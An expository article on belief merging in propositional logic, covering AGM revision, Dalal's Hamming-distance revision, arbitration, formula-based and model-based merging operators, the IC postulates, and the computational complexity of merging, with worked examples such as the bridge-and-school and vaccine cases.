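# Belief Merging: Minimal Change, Majority and Fairness in Combining Knowledge Bases

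## What belief merging is and where it came from

Belief merging is the part of logic and artificial intelligence that studies how to combine several bodies of information into one consistent body when each is consistent in itself but conflicts with the others. The information may come from experts on a panel, the patient records of different hospital units or several sensors in one device. Most of the theory assumes that the sources are independent and equally reliable, and represents their information in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then". The field took shape in the early 1990s as an extension of work on how a single body of beliefs should change. It is closely related to judgement aggregation, the theory of how groups reach joint verdicts, whose best-known puzzle, the discursive dilemma, is that majority votes on connected questions can contradict one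 another.

*An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2017) opens with an example small enough to work by hand. The first source believes a, and also that if b then c. The second believes a and b. The third believes only that a is false. For instance, a could stand for "the bridge is closed", b for "it snowed overnight" and c for "the school is shut". Here, "believes" means only that the source has the formula on record. The source may be a database, and the formula may be false.

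Together, these beliefs are inconsistent, because the bridge cannot be both closed and open. But the conflict concerns only a, since nobody disputes the snow or the rule that snow shuts the school. A group that keeps both must conclude that the school is shut, although no source could have inferred this alone, because one had the rule without the snow, another had the snow without the rule, and the last had neither. Merging can therefore produce beliefs that are new to everyone. On the bridge, two sources stand against one, which is a reason, though not a binding one, for the group to accept a. Some merging methods follow the majority, as Everaere and colleagues point out, while others look for a result as close as possible to each source.

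### The basic vocabulary

An *interpretation* assigns true or false to every atomic proposition, meaning every statement that the logic does not break down further. With the atomic propositions in the order a, b, c, the string 101 is the interpretation in which a and c are true and b is false. Three atomic propositions allow eight interpretations, and n allow 2ⁿ. A *model* of a formula is an interpretation that makes the formula true. A formula is consistent if it has at least one model, and it follows from other formulas if it is true in every model they share.

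A *base* is the finite set of propositional formulas that one source believes, read as their conjunction, so that a model of the base makes all of them true at once. Each base must be consistent. Call the three bases of the example K₁, K₂ and K₃:

| Base | Beliefs | Models (order a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|
| K₁ | a; if b then c | 100, 101, 111 |
| K₂ | a; b | 110, 111 |
| K₃ | not-a | 000, 001, 010, 011 |

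No string appears in all three rows, so the union of the three bases is inconsistent. K₁ and K₂ share one model, 111. The fewer models a base has, the more it commits its source to. K₃ leaves b and c open, while a base with a single model is *complete*, meaning its source has a view on every variable. If the group keeps b and the rule but suspends judgement on a, the merged base has the models 011 and 111. If it also accepts a, only 111 remains.

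The collection of bases to be merged is a *profile*. Profiles are multi-sets, which count repeated members, because the same base may occur several times. If two witnesses assert a and one denies it, an ordinary set of their bases has only two members, so the majority for a is lost. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, merging needs multi-sets to represent how popular a piece of information is, and no majority method could work without them.

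An *integrity constraint* is a formula that the merged result must satisfy whether or not any source believes it. It may express a law, a budget or a physical fact. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a city council deciding what to build on a plot where a playground and a library can both go, but a parking lot and a playground cannot. The constraint "not both a parking lot and a playground" rules out every result that includes both, however many councillors want them.

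A *merging operator* is a function that takes a profile E and an integrity constraint μ and returns one merged base, written Δ_μ(E). The example of the bridge and the school has no constraint, so μ can be any formula that is always true. Because the operator is a function, its designer must decide how to resolve conflicts before seeing any particular one.

### Minimal change for a single body of beliefs

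An operator that ignored its profile and always returned the same consistent base would satisfy these definitions but be useless. A good merged base departs from the sources no more than consistency requires. This principle of minimal change came from the theory of belief revision, which deals with one body of beliefs and one new piece of information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* traces that theory to two traditions that converged in the 1980s. Computer scientists wanted procedures for updating databases, and Jon Doyle's truth maintenance systems of 1979 were an important early result. Philosophers, most notably Isaac Levi, were asking how a rational person should change their mind.

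*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) illustrates the problem with an example adapted from a textbook. Someone believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. It follows that Massaguassú is in Portugal. The person then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. Giving up any one of the three original beliefs restores consistency. Minimal change rules out giving up two when one is enough, but it does not determine which one to give up.

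Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, gave the answer that still dominates the subject, known as AGM after their initials. They distinguished three operations. Expansion adds a belief and removes nothing; contraction removes a belief; revision adds a belief and removes whatever contradicts it. Revising by p amounts to contracting by not-p and then expanding by p, so the main task is to define contraction. Contraction by a proposition takes all the largest subsets of the beliefs that do not imply it, selects the best, and keeps what the selected subsets have in common. In the example, if one of the three subsets is clearly best, only one statement goes. If all three look equally good, all three statements go, because none belongs to every subset. The number of beliefs lost therefore depends on whether there is any reason to prefer one loss to another.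 Alchourrón and colleagues proved that the operations built this way are exactly those that satisfy a list of postulates Gärdenfors had proposed earlier. Merging theory later copied this pairing of a list of conditions with a method for meeting them.

The AGM theory leaves open what makes one subset better than another. Mukesh Dalal, a computer scientist at Rutgers University, proposed a measure in *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision* (1988). Dalal reasoned that the smallest possible change to an interpretation is a change in the truth value of one atomic proposition, and that no atomic proposition should count for more than another. The procedure starts from the models of the old base. If none of them satisfies the new information, it adds every interpretation that differs from one of them in a single truth value, and it repeats this step until some interpretation satisfies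 the new information. The interpretations that satisfy it at that point are the models of the revised base. The number of atomic propositions on which two interpretations differ is their *Hamming distance*, and the distance from an interpretation to a base is its distance to the nearest model of that base.

Suppose the old base consists of the single formula "a and b", whose only model is 11, and the new information is that at least one of the two is false. Changing one truth value gives 10 or 01, and both satisfy the new information. The interpretation 00 also satisfies it but is two changes away, so it is excluded. In the revised base, exactly one of a and b is true. Dalal compared this with four rival methods, all of which returned only the new information and so lost everything in the old base. Two of the four would have agreed with Dalal's result if the old base had listed a and b as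 separate formulas, even though the two versions of the base mean the same thing.

Numbers turned out to be dispensable. In 1991 Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon showed that a ranking is enough. Assign to each base K a ranking of all interpretations, ties allowed, in which the models of K share first place and logically equivalent bases have the same ranking. To revise K by μ, keep those models of μ that stand highest in the ranking for K. In symbols, with ∘ for revision, mod for "the models of" and ≤_K for the ranking:

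mod(K ∘ μ) = min(mod(μ), ≤_K)

The revision operators that satisfy the AGM postulates are exactly the ones that arise this way. Dalal's operator is a special case that ranks worlds by Hamming distance. Adam Grove had described a similar model in 1988, with the worlds compatible with a person's beliefs at the centre and all other worlds in spheres around them. Revision moves to the innermost sphere that contains a world where the new information holds.

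### When no source has priority

Belief revision rests on what Dalal called the primacy of new information. The new information is always accepted, and the only open question is how much of the old base to keep. This suits a correction from a trusted authority, but not a disagreement between two equally competent experts, because the order in which they spoke is no reason to side with either.

Suppose we apply Dalal's revision to the three bases in the bridge and school example one after another. In the order K₁, K₂, K₃, the first two combine without conflict to give 111, and K₃ then forces a change to 011, the nearest interpretation in which a is false. In the order K₃, K₁, K₂, the result is 111. Both orders agree about the snow and the school, but whether the bridge is closed depends on which base comes last. If K₃ comes last, the result makes a false even though two sources support it.

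Peter Revesz, a computer scientist then at the University of Nebraska, made the contrast explicit with the example of a jury in *On the Semantics of Theory Change* (1993). Suppose a prosecutor calls witnesses in order of reliability, and a distant relative testifies that the defendant drank socially, then a close relative that the defendant was an alcoholic. The jury should *revise* its beliefs. If the prosecutor instead calls witnesses in order of time, and one reports that the defendant bought a gun in January and the next that the defendant sold it in February, the jury should *update* its beliefs, because the world changed and neither witness was wrong. But if nine members of a crowd testify that A started a brawl and two that B did, no testimony is better or later than the rest. Revesz named the operation for this case *arbitration*. It treats new information as "simply one voice against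 a set of others", so the order of the inputs must not matter.

Least change means something different in arbitration than in revision. Revision selects the models of the new information that are nearest to some model of the old base. Arbitration, as Revesz defines it, selects from all interpretations those closest overall to the models of both sides.

Some forms of belief revision do not automatically favor new information. In semi-revision, for instance, a new sentence is accepted only if there is more reason to believe it than the beliefs it contradicts. Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, point out that these operations still take two inputs at a time and do not extend easily to n sources. Having several sources also raises the question of how to settle conflicts among parties with equal standing, which does not arise for one reasoner with one body of beliefs. Konieczny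 and Pino Pérez call this the social aspect of merging. They also show that if the profile contains a single base, merging it under the constraint μ is an AGM revision of that base by μ. The constraint takes the place of the new information, as the one thing certain to hold in the result, and the sources take the place of the old beliefs.

In 1991 Chitta Baral, Sarit Kraus and Jack Minker pooled the formulas of all the bases and worked with the maximal consistent subsets of the pool, those to which no further formula could be added without contradiction. Pooling erases the record of who believed what, so their method cannot count supporters. Revesz's arbitration followed in 1993, with a weighted version in which larger groups counted for more. Paolo Liberatore and Marco Schaerf gave axioms for arbitration in 1995, but only between two bases. In the later 1990s Jinxin Lin and Mendelzon, who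 had also worked on revision, introduced a majority postulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on merging says that no earlier method could take account of popularity, which somewhat understates Revesz's weighted version. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez brought these approaches together in 1998 with postulates that separate majority operators from arbitration operators, and in 1999 and 2002 they added integrity constraints. The resulting nine conditions, IC0 to IC8, are now the standard framework.

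The standard framework allows more than one answer to two questions that recur in this history. The first is what counts as the least change. Counting whole formulas and counting atomic propositions can give different results even for a single base, as Dalal's example showed. The second is how to weigh changes to different sources. If the group accepts that the bridge is closed, one source has to give way; if it accepts that the bridge is open, two do. Adding up the losses favours the closed bridge. Comparing only the largest loss to any one source favours neither, since each source that gives way does so on a single proposition.

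## Keeping as many formulas as possible

The most literal reading of minimal change is to give up as few of the sources' formulas as possible. Baral, Kraus and Minker (1991), in *Combining Multiple Knowledge Bases*, gave algorithms for this, based on the *maximal consistent subsets* of the pooled formulas. Under a constraint μ, each of these subsets also contains μ, and adding any further formula from the pool would make it inconsistent. There are usually several such subsets, and the merged base is their disjunction, so the group accepts whatever follows from every one of them.

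In the example of the bridge and the school, the pool contains a, not-a, b, and "if b then c". Since a and not-a contradict each other, the pool has two maximal consistent subsets, one with a and one with not-a. Both contain b and the rule, so both imply c. The group concludes that it snowed and that the school is shut, and it suspends judgement on the bridge.

### Four operators

"As many as possible" can mean several things once there is a constraint. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2011), in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, list four operators that differ on this point. C1, C3 and C4 go back to a 1992 paper by Baral, Kraus, Minker and V. S. Subrahmanian. Sébastien Konieczny later modified C3 to obtain C5. (C2 turned out to be equivalent to C1.)

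The example of the city council, whose plot cannot hold both a playground and a parking lot, shows the differences. Suppose one councillor wants a playground, one wants a library and one wants a parking lot. A fourth then joins, who demands only that there be no parking lot.

| Operator | Subsets that form the result | Three councillors | Four councillors |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | All maximal consistent subsets that contain the constraint | Library, and exactly one of playground and parking lot | The same |
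| C4 | Only those subsets of C1 with the most formulas | As C1 | Playground, library, no parking lot |
| C3 | Maximal consistent subsets of the pool alone, if compatible with the constraint | Contradiction | Playground, library, no parking lot |
| C5 | As C3, with the constraint added; if no subset qualifies, the constraint alone | Only the constraint | Playground, library, no parking lot |

C1 and C4 apply the constraint while they build the subsets, whereas C3 and C5 build the subsets first and apply it afterwards. The three original wishes are consistent with one another, so for C3 and C5 the only maximal subset is the whole pool, and the constraint rules it out. C3 then returns nothing, and C5 returns only the constraint, which drops the library even though nobody objected to it. Oddly, adding an opponent of the parking lot brings the library back, because the pool then has a second maximal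 subset, which satisfies the constraint. C3 also never adds the constraint to its result, a defect that the table does not show. If the only councillor asked for a library, the result would still permit a playground and a parking lot side by side.

### The same beliefs in different words

All four operators work on formulas as the sources wrote them, so logically equivalent bases can give different results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example of Konieczny's. One source has the base {a, b}, and another has {not-b}. The maximal consistent subsets are {a, b} and {a, not-b}, and a belongs to both, so the group accepts a. If the first source instead writes its beliefs as the single formula "a and b", the subsets become {a and b} and {not-b}. The second does not entail a, so the group no longer accepts a. The two versions of the base have the same models, so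 this violates postulate IC3, which requires equivalent inputs to give equivalent results.

Under C4, the way a source words its beliefs can even decide which source prevails. Suppose one source lists a, b, and "a and b", while the other lists only not-a. One maximal consistent subset contains all three formulas from the first source, and the other contains not-a and b. C4 selects the first subset because it has more formulas. If the first source had listed only the equivalent formula "a and b", the result would have been a tie.

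Dependence on wording can be useful, however, because a list can show which beliefs its author would give up separately. A doctor who records a fever and a rash after two examinations has no reason to doubt the rash if the thermometer proves faulty, so it is natural to write the findings as two formulas. An investor who expects two share prices to rise because of a single rumour should drop both predictions if the rumour is false, so it is natural to write them as one. Konieczny, Lang and Marquis (2004), in *DA2 merging operators*, defend sensitivity to wording on similar grounds. Separate formulas in a base can stand for distinct reasons, and listing a belief is a simple way to mark it as more important than beliefs that only follow from the list. The drawback, they note, is that the comma between two formulas no longer means "and" but becomes a connective whose meaning is not determined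 by the truth values of the formulas. This defence works only if the sources choose their wording with such distinctions in mind, which is doubtful for, say, databases whose format dictates how they record a fact.

### Bringing the sources back in

Another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the effect of losing the record of who believed what. Four medical experts assess four vaccines for people over 65. Let a, b, c and d say that vaccines A, B, C and D are effective. Two experts have the base {a, b}, one has {not-a, d}, and one has {a, if b then c}. The pool is {a, not-a, b, if b then c, d}, and it has two maximal consistent subsets, which differ only over a. The group therefore accepts b, c and d but has no view on vaccine A, although three experts consider it effective and only one does not. If a hundred more experts reported {a, b}, the result would be the same,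 because the pool is an ordinary set and contains a only once.

Counting formulas can even favour the minority. Konieczny, Lang and Marquis give an example with these four bases:

- {a, b, c, if a then not-b}
- {a, b}
- {not-a, not-b}
- {a, if a then b}

Three of the four bases contain a, yet C1 accepts only c, and C4 accepts c and not-a. C4 accepts not-a because both conditionals are automatically true when a is false, so a consistent subset with not-a can hold five of the seven formulas in the pool, while one with a can hold only four. One of the operators that Konieczny and colleagues propose instead counts a formula once for every source that lists it. It accepts a, b and c, because making all three true makes only three entries false, while every alternative makes at least four false. The example also shows an advantage of working with formulas, since the first base's uncontested belief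 c survives even though that base contradicts itself.

Konieczny (2000), in *On the difference between merging knowledge bases and combining them*, proposed a different repair. It keeps the maximal consistent subsets but uses the original bases to choose among them. The model is the AGM theory of contraction, in which a selection function picks the best of the largest subsets. Konieczny studied three criteria:

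- **Compatibility:** choose the subsets that are consistent with the most bases.
- **Difference:** for each base, count the formulas that occur in the base or in the subset but not in both, and choose the subsets with the smallest total.
- **Overlap:** count the formulas that the subset shares with each base, and choose the subsets with the largest total.

In the vaccine example, the subset with a is compatible with three bases, and the subset with not-a is compatible with one. Their total differences are 10 and 14, and their total overlaps are 7 and 5, respectively. All three criteria therefore select the subset with a, so the group accepts that vaccine A is effective.

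Difference and overlap can favor different subsets when the subsets differ in size. Suppose k of n bases list a formula. Including that formula in a subset raises the overlap by k, which is never a disadvantage. But it changes the total difference by n − 2k, so under the difference criterion the formula counts against the subset if fewer than half of the bases list it.

Konieczny and Pino Pérez report which postulates the three criteria satisfy when they choose among the subsets of C1:

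| Condition | C1 alone | Compatibility | Difference | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC3: wording makes no difference | no | no | no | no |
| IC4: neither of two sources gets preference | yes | yes | yes | no |
| IC5: what two groups both allow, they still allow when joined | yes | yes | no | yes |
| IC6: if two groups' results are compatible, joining them allows nothing else | no | no | no | yes |
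| IC8: a tighter constraint admits nothing new while an old option survives | no | no | yes | yes |
| Majority: a view prevails if repeated often enough | no | yes | yes | yes |

All four versions satisfy the remaining postulates, IC0, IC1, IC2 and IC7. Selection thus gains the majority property in every case, but no version satisfies every postulate. Overlap comes closest, but it fails IC4, for example when {a, b, a and b} is merged with {not-a}. The subset with all three formulas from the first base has an overlap of 3 and the subset {not-a, b} has an overlap of 2, so the result favours the source with the longer list. None of the criteria could restore IC3, since each chooses among subsets that already depend on how the formulas are worded.

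Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, in *Disjunctive Merging*, consider the disjunction property the main attraction of these operators. It means that the result allows only interpretations that at least one source allows, if the constraint permits any of these. C1 has this property when each base is a single formula, but can lack it when bases are lists. For example, pooling the bases {a, b} and {not-a, not-b} gives four maximal consistent subsets, including {a, not-b}, which neither source allows. *Disjunctive Merging* lists the failure of IC3, vulnerability to sources that lie, and the difficulty of the computation as drawbacks. If one source affirms and another denies each of n atomic propositions, in separate formulas, the pool has 2ⁿ maximal consistent subsets.

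Restricting the language can reduce the computation required. In *Exploring the rationality of some syntactic merging operators*, Chacón and Pino Pérez allow only facts and if-then rules, and their only rule of inference derives b from a and "if a then b". Their simplest operator revises each of two bases by the other and keeps the facts that follow from both results. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the bases, but its output still depends on how they are worded. For example, b is the only fact that follows from {b, if a then c}, just as from {b}, and a is the only fact that follows from {a, if b then c}, just as from {a}. But merging the two longer bases yields c, while merging {a} and {b} does not.

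### Renaming the atoms

Delgrande and Schaub (2005), in *A Consistency-Based Framework for Merging Knowledge Bases*, apply maximal consistency to equivalences between atoms instead of to the sources' formulas. They give each source its own copy of the vocabulary, so that p becomes p₁ in one base and p₂ in another. The renamed bases cannot conflict, because p₁ and not-p₂ are about different atoms. They then add equivalences such as p₁ ↔ p₂, meaning that the two copies of p have the same truth value, until no more can be added consistently. The group accepts a formula if its copy in each source's vocabulary follows from the renamed bases and the added equivalences. If there are several maximal sets of equivalences, the formula must pass this test for all of them.

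Suppose one base is "p and q and r" and the other is "p and not-q and s". The copies of p, r and s can be equated, but those of q cannot, since q₁ is true and q₂ is false. r₂ follows from r₁ and r₁ ↔ r₂, and s₁ follows from s₂ in the same way. The group accepts p, r and s and leaves q open. In the earlier case of a source that believes a and b and another that believes not-b, the group accepts a whether the first source writes one formula or two. This method removes links between the sources' copies of an atom instead of removing formulas, so the way a source divides its beliefs into formulas no longer matters.

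Delgrande and Schaub test the method on two analysts, one of whom predicts that four shares will all rise and the other that none will. No equivalence is possible, so the result is that either all four rise or none does. This is reasonable if one analyst is known to be reliable but nobody knows which. It is implausible if the share prices are independent, because some may rise while others do not. For such cases they offer a variant, *projection*, which links each source's copy of an atom to a neutral copy instead of to the other sources' copies. For each share, the neutral copy can agree with either analyst, which gives 16 maximal sets of equivalences. Together, these leave every combination of rises and falls open. C1 can give either answer too, depending on how the forecasts are written. It gives "all or none" if each forecast is one long conjunction, and no conclusion if each is a list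 of four formulas. With renaming, the designer chooses between the two answers explicitly.

The basic renaming method does not account for majorities. It gives the same result however many times a base is repeated, and Konieczny and Pino Pérez object that it drops a belief shared by every source but one. But the 2005 paper by Delgrande and Schaub includes a version of projection that responds to numbers, because it adds equivalences only in groups of a fixed size. Suppose there are four sources. All four accept p, three accept q and one denies it, and two accept r and two deny it. If each group must link three sources to the neutral copy, the result is p and q. A fifth source that accepts all three formulas adds r. Delgrande and Schaub also allow trust to vary by subject. For example, if one analyst knows more about the first two shares and predicts that they will rise, and another knows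 more about the last two and predicts that they will not, the merged forecast adopts both predictions.

Other approaches keep the contradiction and change the logic. In *Merging and Evolution of Data Bases* (Martins and Rodrigues, 2026), a statement that is true in one database and false in another can have the truth value "both". Unlike a contradiction in classical logic, such a statement does not imply every other statement.

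## Choosing the state of the world closest to all sources

The results of merging methods that count formulas depend on how the sources word their beliefs. Model-based merging avoids this by comparing interpretations, or complete states of the world. It measures the distance from each possible state to each source's beliefs, combines the distances into one score per state, and keeps the states with the lowest score. Each distance depends only on which states satisfy the source's beliefs, so rewording those beliefs without changing their meaning cannot change the result.

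### From distances to a merged base

The designer chooses a distance d between interpretations, such as Hamming distance, and a function f that combines several distances into one score, such as their sum. The operator then works in three steps.

1. Measure the distance from each interpretation ω to each base K, which is the distance to the nearest model of K:
 d(ω, K) = min d(ω, ω′) over all models ω′ of K
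2. Combine the distances to the n bases of the profile E:
 d(ω, E) = f(d(ω, K₁), …, d(ω, Kₙ))
3. Keep the models of the constraint μ with the lowest score:
 mod(Δ_μ(E)) = the ω in mod(μ) for which d(ω, E) is smallest

Because step 1 uses each source's nearest model, a source has no influence on an atomic proposition it leaves entirely open. With a single source and Hamming distance, the procedure is Dalal's revision.

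Konieczny and Pino Pérez require only that the distance d be the same in both directions and be 0 exactly when the two interpretations are identical. The triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route) need not hold. The combining function f must never decrease when one of the distances increases, must be 0 exactly when every distance is 0, and must leave a single distance unchanged. These conditions on 0 ensure that if some interpretation satisfies the constraint and all the bases, only such interpretations score 0, and the merged base is the conjunction of the constraint and all the bases.

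In the example of the bridge and the school, K₁ believes that the bridge is closed (a) and that snow shuts the school (if b then c), K₂ believes that the bridge is closed and that it snowed, and K₃ believes that the bridge is open. These are the Hamming distances, with their sum and the largest of the three:

| Interpretation (a, b, c) | K₁ | K₂ | K₃ | Sum | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
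| 001 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 010 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **111** | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 1 |

The row for 010 shows how step 1 works. In this state the bridge is open, it snowed, and the school is open. Closing the bridge gives 110, which still breaks K₁'s rule that snow shuts the school. K₁'s nearest models, 100 and 111, are both two changes away from 010.

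Under sum, 111 has the smallest total distance, 1, so the group believes that the bridge is closed, that it snowed, and that the school is shut. The merged result gives up only K₃'s belief about the bridge.

Taking the largest distance instead of the sum works badly here. Five interpretations tie at 1, including 100, in which it did not snow, so the group would give up its belief that it snowed, which nobody disputes. This happens because every state of the world contradicts at least one source, and once one source is at distance 1, putting a second at distance 1 does not increase the largest distance.

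### Combining the distances

The function Gmax, also known as leximax, gives priority to the largest distance and uses the other distances to break ties. It lists each interpretation's distances in descending order and prefers the list with the smaller number at the first place where two lists differ. In the example, 111 has the list (1, 0, 0) and 011 has (1, 1, 0), so Gmax prefers 111. Gmin compares the lists in the same way but puts the distances in ascending order, so the distance to the closest source is compared first.

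These functions give different results in an example from Everaere and colleagues. In K₁, a, b and c are all false, and in K₃ they are all true. K₂ allows the interpretations 001, 110 and 111. The constraint requires a or c to be true, and if both are true, it also requires b. Five interpretations satisfy it. The lowest scores are in bold.

| Interpretation | K₁ | K₂ | K₃ | Sum | Sum of squares | Gmax list | Gmin list |
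|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 2 | **3** | **5** | **2, 1, 0** | 0, 1, 2 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |
| 110 | 2 | 0 | 1 | **3** | **5** | **2, 1, 0** | 0, 1, 2 |
| 111 | 3 | 0 | 0 | **3** | 9 | 3, 0, 0 | **0, 0, 3** |

Gmin selects 111, which satisfies K₂ and K₃ but is as far from K₁ as possible. Gmax and the sum of squares select 001 and 110, which keep every source within two changes. Under sum, 001, 110 and 111 tie at 3, so the merged base has exactly the models of K₂. Everaere and colleagues write that Gmin and sum select 111 because they are majority operators, but this does not explain why sum also selects 001 and 110. A majority operator guarantees only that a view prevails if enough sources repeat it. Here, adding one more copy of K₃ is enough to make sum select only 111, since the totals become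 5 for 001, 4 for 110 and 3 for 111.

001 and 110 tie under Gmax because Gmax sorts each interpretation's distances separately. The largest distance is to K₃ for 001 and to K₁ for 110. If the distances were instead listed in the order K₁, K₂, K₃, they would be (1, 0, 2) for 001 and (2, 0, 1) for 110, and 001 would win only because K₁ came first.

Squaring the distances makes one large distance count for more than several small ones with the same total, and higher powers strengthen the effect. With a high enough power, the sum ranks interpretations exactly as Gmax does. In this example, squaring is enough to select the same two interpretations.

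Sum can also fail to distinguish interpretations that treat the sources very differently. In *SAT Encodings for Distance-Based Belief Merging Operators*, Konieczny, Lagniez and Marquis give an example with three sources and a constraint that allows four interpretations, each at a total distance of 3 from the sources. Two have distances of 1, 1 and 1, and the other two have distances of 0, 1 and 2. Sum keeps all four, so its result is equivalent to the constraint, while Gmax selects the even pair and Gmin selects the uneven pair.

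A single formula covers sum, the largest distance and Gmax. In *DA2 merging operators*, Konieczny and colleagues sort the distances from largest to smallest, multiply each by a weight that depends on its position, and add the products. Setting every weight to 1 gives the sum, and setting the first to 1 and the rest to 0 gives the largest distance. Weights that are decreasing powers of a number greater than any distance give Gmax. No distance in the table above exceeds 3, so the weights 16, 4 and 1 work. The list (2, 1, 0) becomes 36 and (3, 0, 0) becomes 48. Weights can also depend on the source instead of the position, which is useful when some sources are more reliable than others.

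Sum, Gmax, Gmin and the sums of powers satisfy all nine IC postulates with any distance, while the largest distance alone does not. The choice between sum and Gmax therefore depends mainly on whether the group should minimise its total loss or protect its worst-off member.

### Choosing the distance

The drastic distance from an interpretation to a base is 0 if the interpretation is a model of the base and 1 if it is not. The sum of these distances is the number of sources the interpretation fails to satisfy, so minimizing it selects the interpretations that satisfy the most sources. Gmax and Gmin give the same result as sum because, once sorted, two lists of zeros and ones can differ only in how many ones they contain. In the example from Everaere and colleagues, all three select 111, which satisfies two sources.

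The drastic distance treats all states that differ from a source's report as equally far from it, however small the difference. Suppose two witnesses agree that the door and the window of a house were open, but one reports that only the hall light was on and the other that only the porch light was on. Both lights run off one switch, so the constraint is that they are on or off together, and no permitted state matches either report. Under the drastic distance, all eight permitted states tie at a total of 2, so the merged result doesn't even include the open door and window. Under Hamming distance with sum, only the two permitted states with the door and window open reach the minimum of 2. The merged result then keeps the door and window open and leaves undecided whether the lights were on.

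A weakness of Hamming distance is that it depends on which propositions the designer treats as atomic. It also treats all atomic propositions as equally important, but weights can correct this. Konieczny and colleagues give the example of witnesses to a murder, where a means "the murderer was a man" and b means "the murderer had an umbrella". If a has the larger weight, a state that contradicts a witness only about the umbrella is closer to the testimony than a state that contradicts the witness only about the murderer's sex. This makes sense if witnesses are more likely to be wrong about umbrellas than about sex.

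### Sources that contradict themselves

Step 1 of the procedure requires every base to have a model. DA2 operators, named for a distance and two aggregation steps, relax this requirement. They measure the distance from an interpretation to each formula in a base, combine those distances into one for the base, and then combine the distances for all the bases. A base can therefore be inconsistent as long as each of its formulas is consistent.

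Konieczny and colleagues test the method on four bases:

- K₁: a and b and c; if a then not-b
- K₂: a and b
- K₃: not-a and not-b; not-b
- K₄: a; if a then b

K₁ is inconsistent, but it is the only base with any information about c. One operator uses Hamming distance, adds the distances to the formulas in each base, and combines these totals across bases with Gmax. It selects 101, which is at distance 1 from every base, while every other interpretation is at distance 2 or more from at least one. The group therefore accepts a and c and rejects b. If sum replaces Gmax, 101 and 111 tie with a total distance of 4, so the group still accepts a and c but leaves b open.

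Wording matters again, because the distances are computed first for each formula. In K₃, "not-a and not-b" already implies "not-b". Yet if K₃ omitted "not-b", 011 would also be at distance 1 from every base, and the first operator would leave both a and b undecided. The choice of functions matters even more. Konieczny and colleagues try twelve combinations of distance and functions on these four bases and obtain eight different results. With the drastic distance, one combination accepts both a and b, and another rejects both. The designer therefore needs a reason for the choice that does not depend on the case at hand.

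### What the conflict is about

A distance measures how much two interpretations differ but not where. *Conflict-Based Merging Operators* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2008) replaces the distance with the set of atomic propositions on which the interpretations differ. Each interpretation then has a *conflict vector*, which lists one such set for each source. An interpretation has several possible vectors if a source's nearest models differ from it in different ways.

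Suppose two interpretations are each at Hamming distance 1 from four sources. The first has conflict vector ({a}, {a}, {a}, {a}), and the second has ({a}, {b}, {c}, {d}). Every operator based on Hamming distance treats them alike. But the first conflicts with every source on a, so changing the truth value of a would satisfy them all, while the second conflicts with each source on a different atomic proposition. One refinement ranks interpretations by Gmax and breaks ties by counting the atomic propositions that appear anywhere in the vector. The counts here are 1 and 4, so the first interpretation ranks higher.

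The refinement violates IC5, which requires that any outcome two groups both allow separately is still allowed when they join. In the counterexample of Everaere and colleagues, the constraint allows only 000 and 111. In one group, 000 contradicts one member over a and 111 contradicts the other over a, so the two tie. In another group, 000 contradicts one member over a and 111 contradicts the other over b, so they tie again. When the groups join, the conflicts of 000 involve only a, while those of 111 involve both a and b, so 111 is ruled out. The overlap between the two groups' conflicts appears only when all the sources are considered together. The refinement also violates IC6, and Everaere and colleagues leave open whether any operator can make such fine distinctions and still satisfy both conditions.

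### The cost of computing a merged base

The standard computational problem is to decide whether a given formula follows from the merged base. For an ordinary base, the same problem is coNP-complete. Roughly, this means that a "no" answer has a short proof, namely an interpretation that makes the base true and the formula false, and that no problem whose "no" answers have short proofs is harder.

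Konieczny and colleagues prove that merging is harder still for every operator that always returns a consistent result and returns the conjunction of the sources when they are consistent with one another. Take two formulas φ and ψ with no atomic proposition in common, and let x be a new one. One source believes "φ or x", the other believes "φ or not-x", and we ask whether "φ and not-ψ" follows from the merged base. If φ is consistent, the merged base is equivalent to φ, so the answer is yes exactly when ψ is inconsistent. If φ is inconsistent, the answer is no, because a consistent base never implies a contradiction. An algorithm for merging can therefore decide whether one formula is consistent and another is not. This problem is complete for the class BH₂, which combines one question from NP, where "yes" answers have short proofs, with one from coNP.

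The upper bounds come from a two-stage algorithm. It first uses binary search to find the lowest score of any permitted interpretation. Each step of the search checks whether some permitted interpretation scores k or less, which is a problem in NP. The algorithm then checks whether any interpretation with the lowest score makes the formula false, which is also in NP. If none does, the formula follows from the merged base.

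The number of questions the search needs depends on how large the scores can become. Sums of Hamming distances stay small, so a number of questions proportional to the logarithm of the input's size is enough, and the problem is complete for the class Θ₂ᵖ. Sum with the drastic distance is also Θ₂ᵖ-complete. Gmax turns a list of distances into a score that grows exponentially with the number of sources, so the search can need many more questions, though still polynomially many. With Hamming distance, both Gmax and Gmin are complete for the class Δ₂ᵖ, which allows polynomially many questions.

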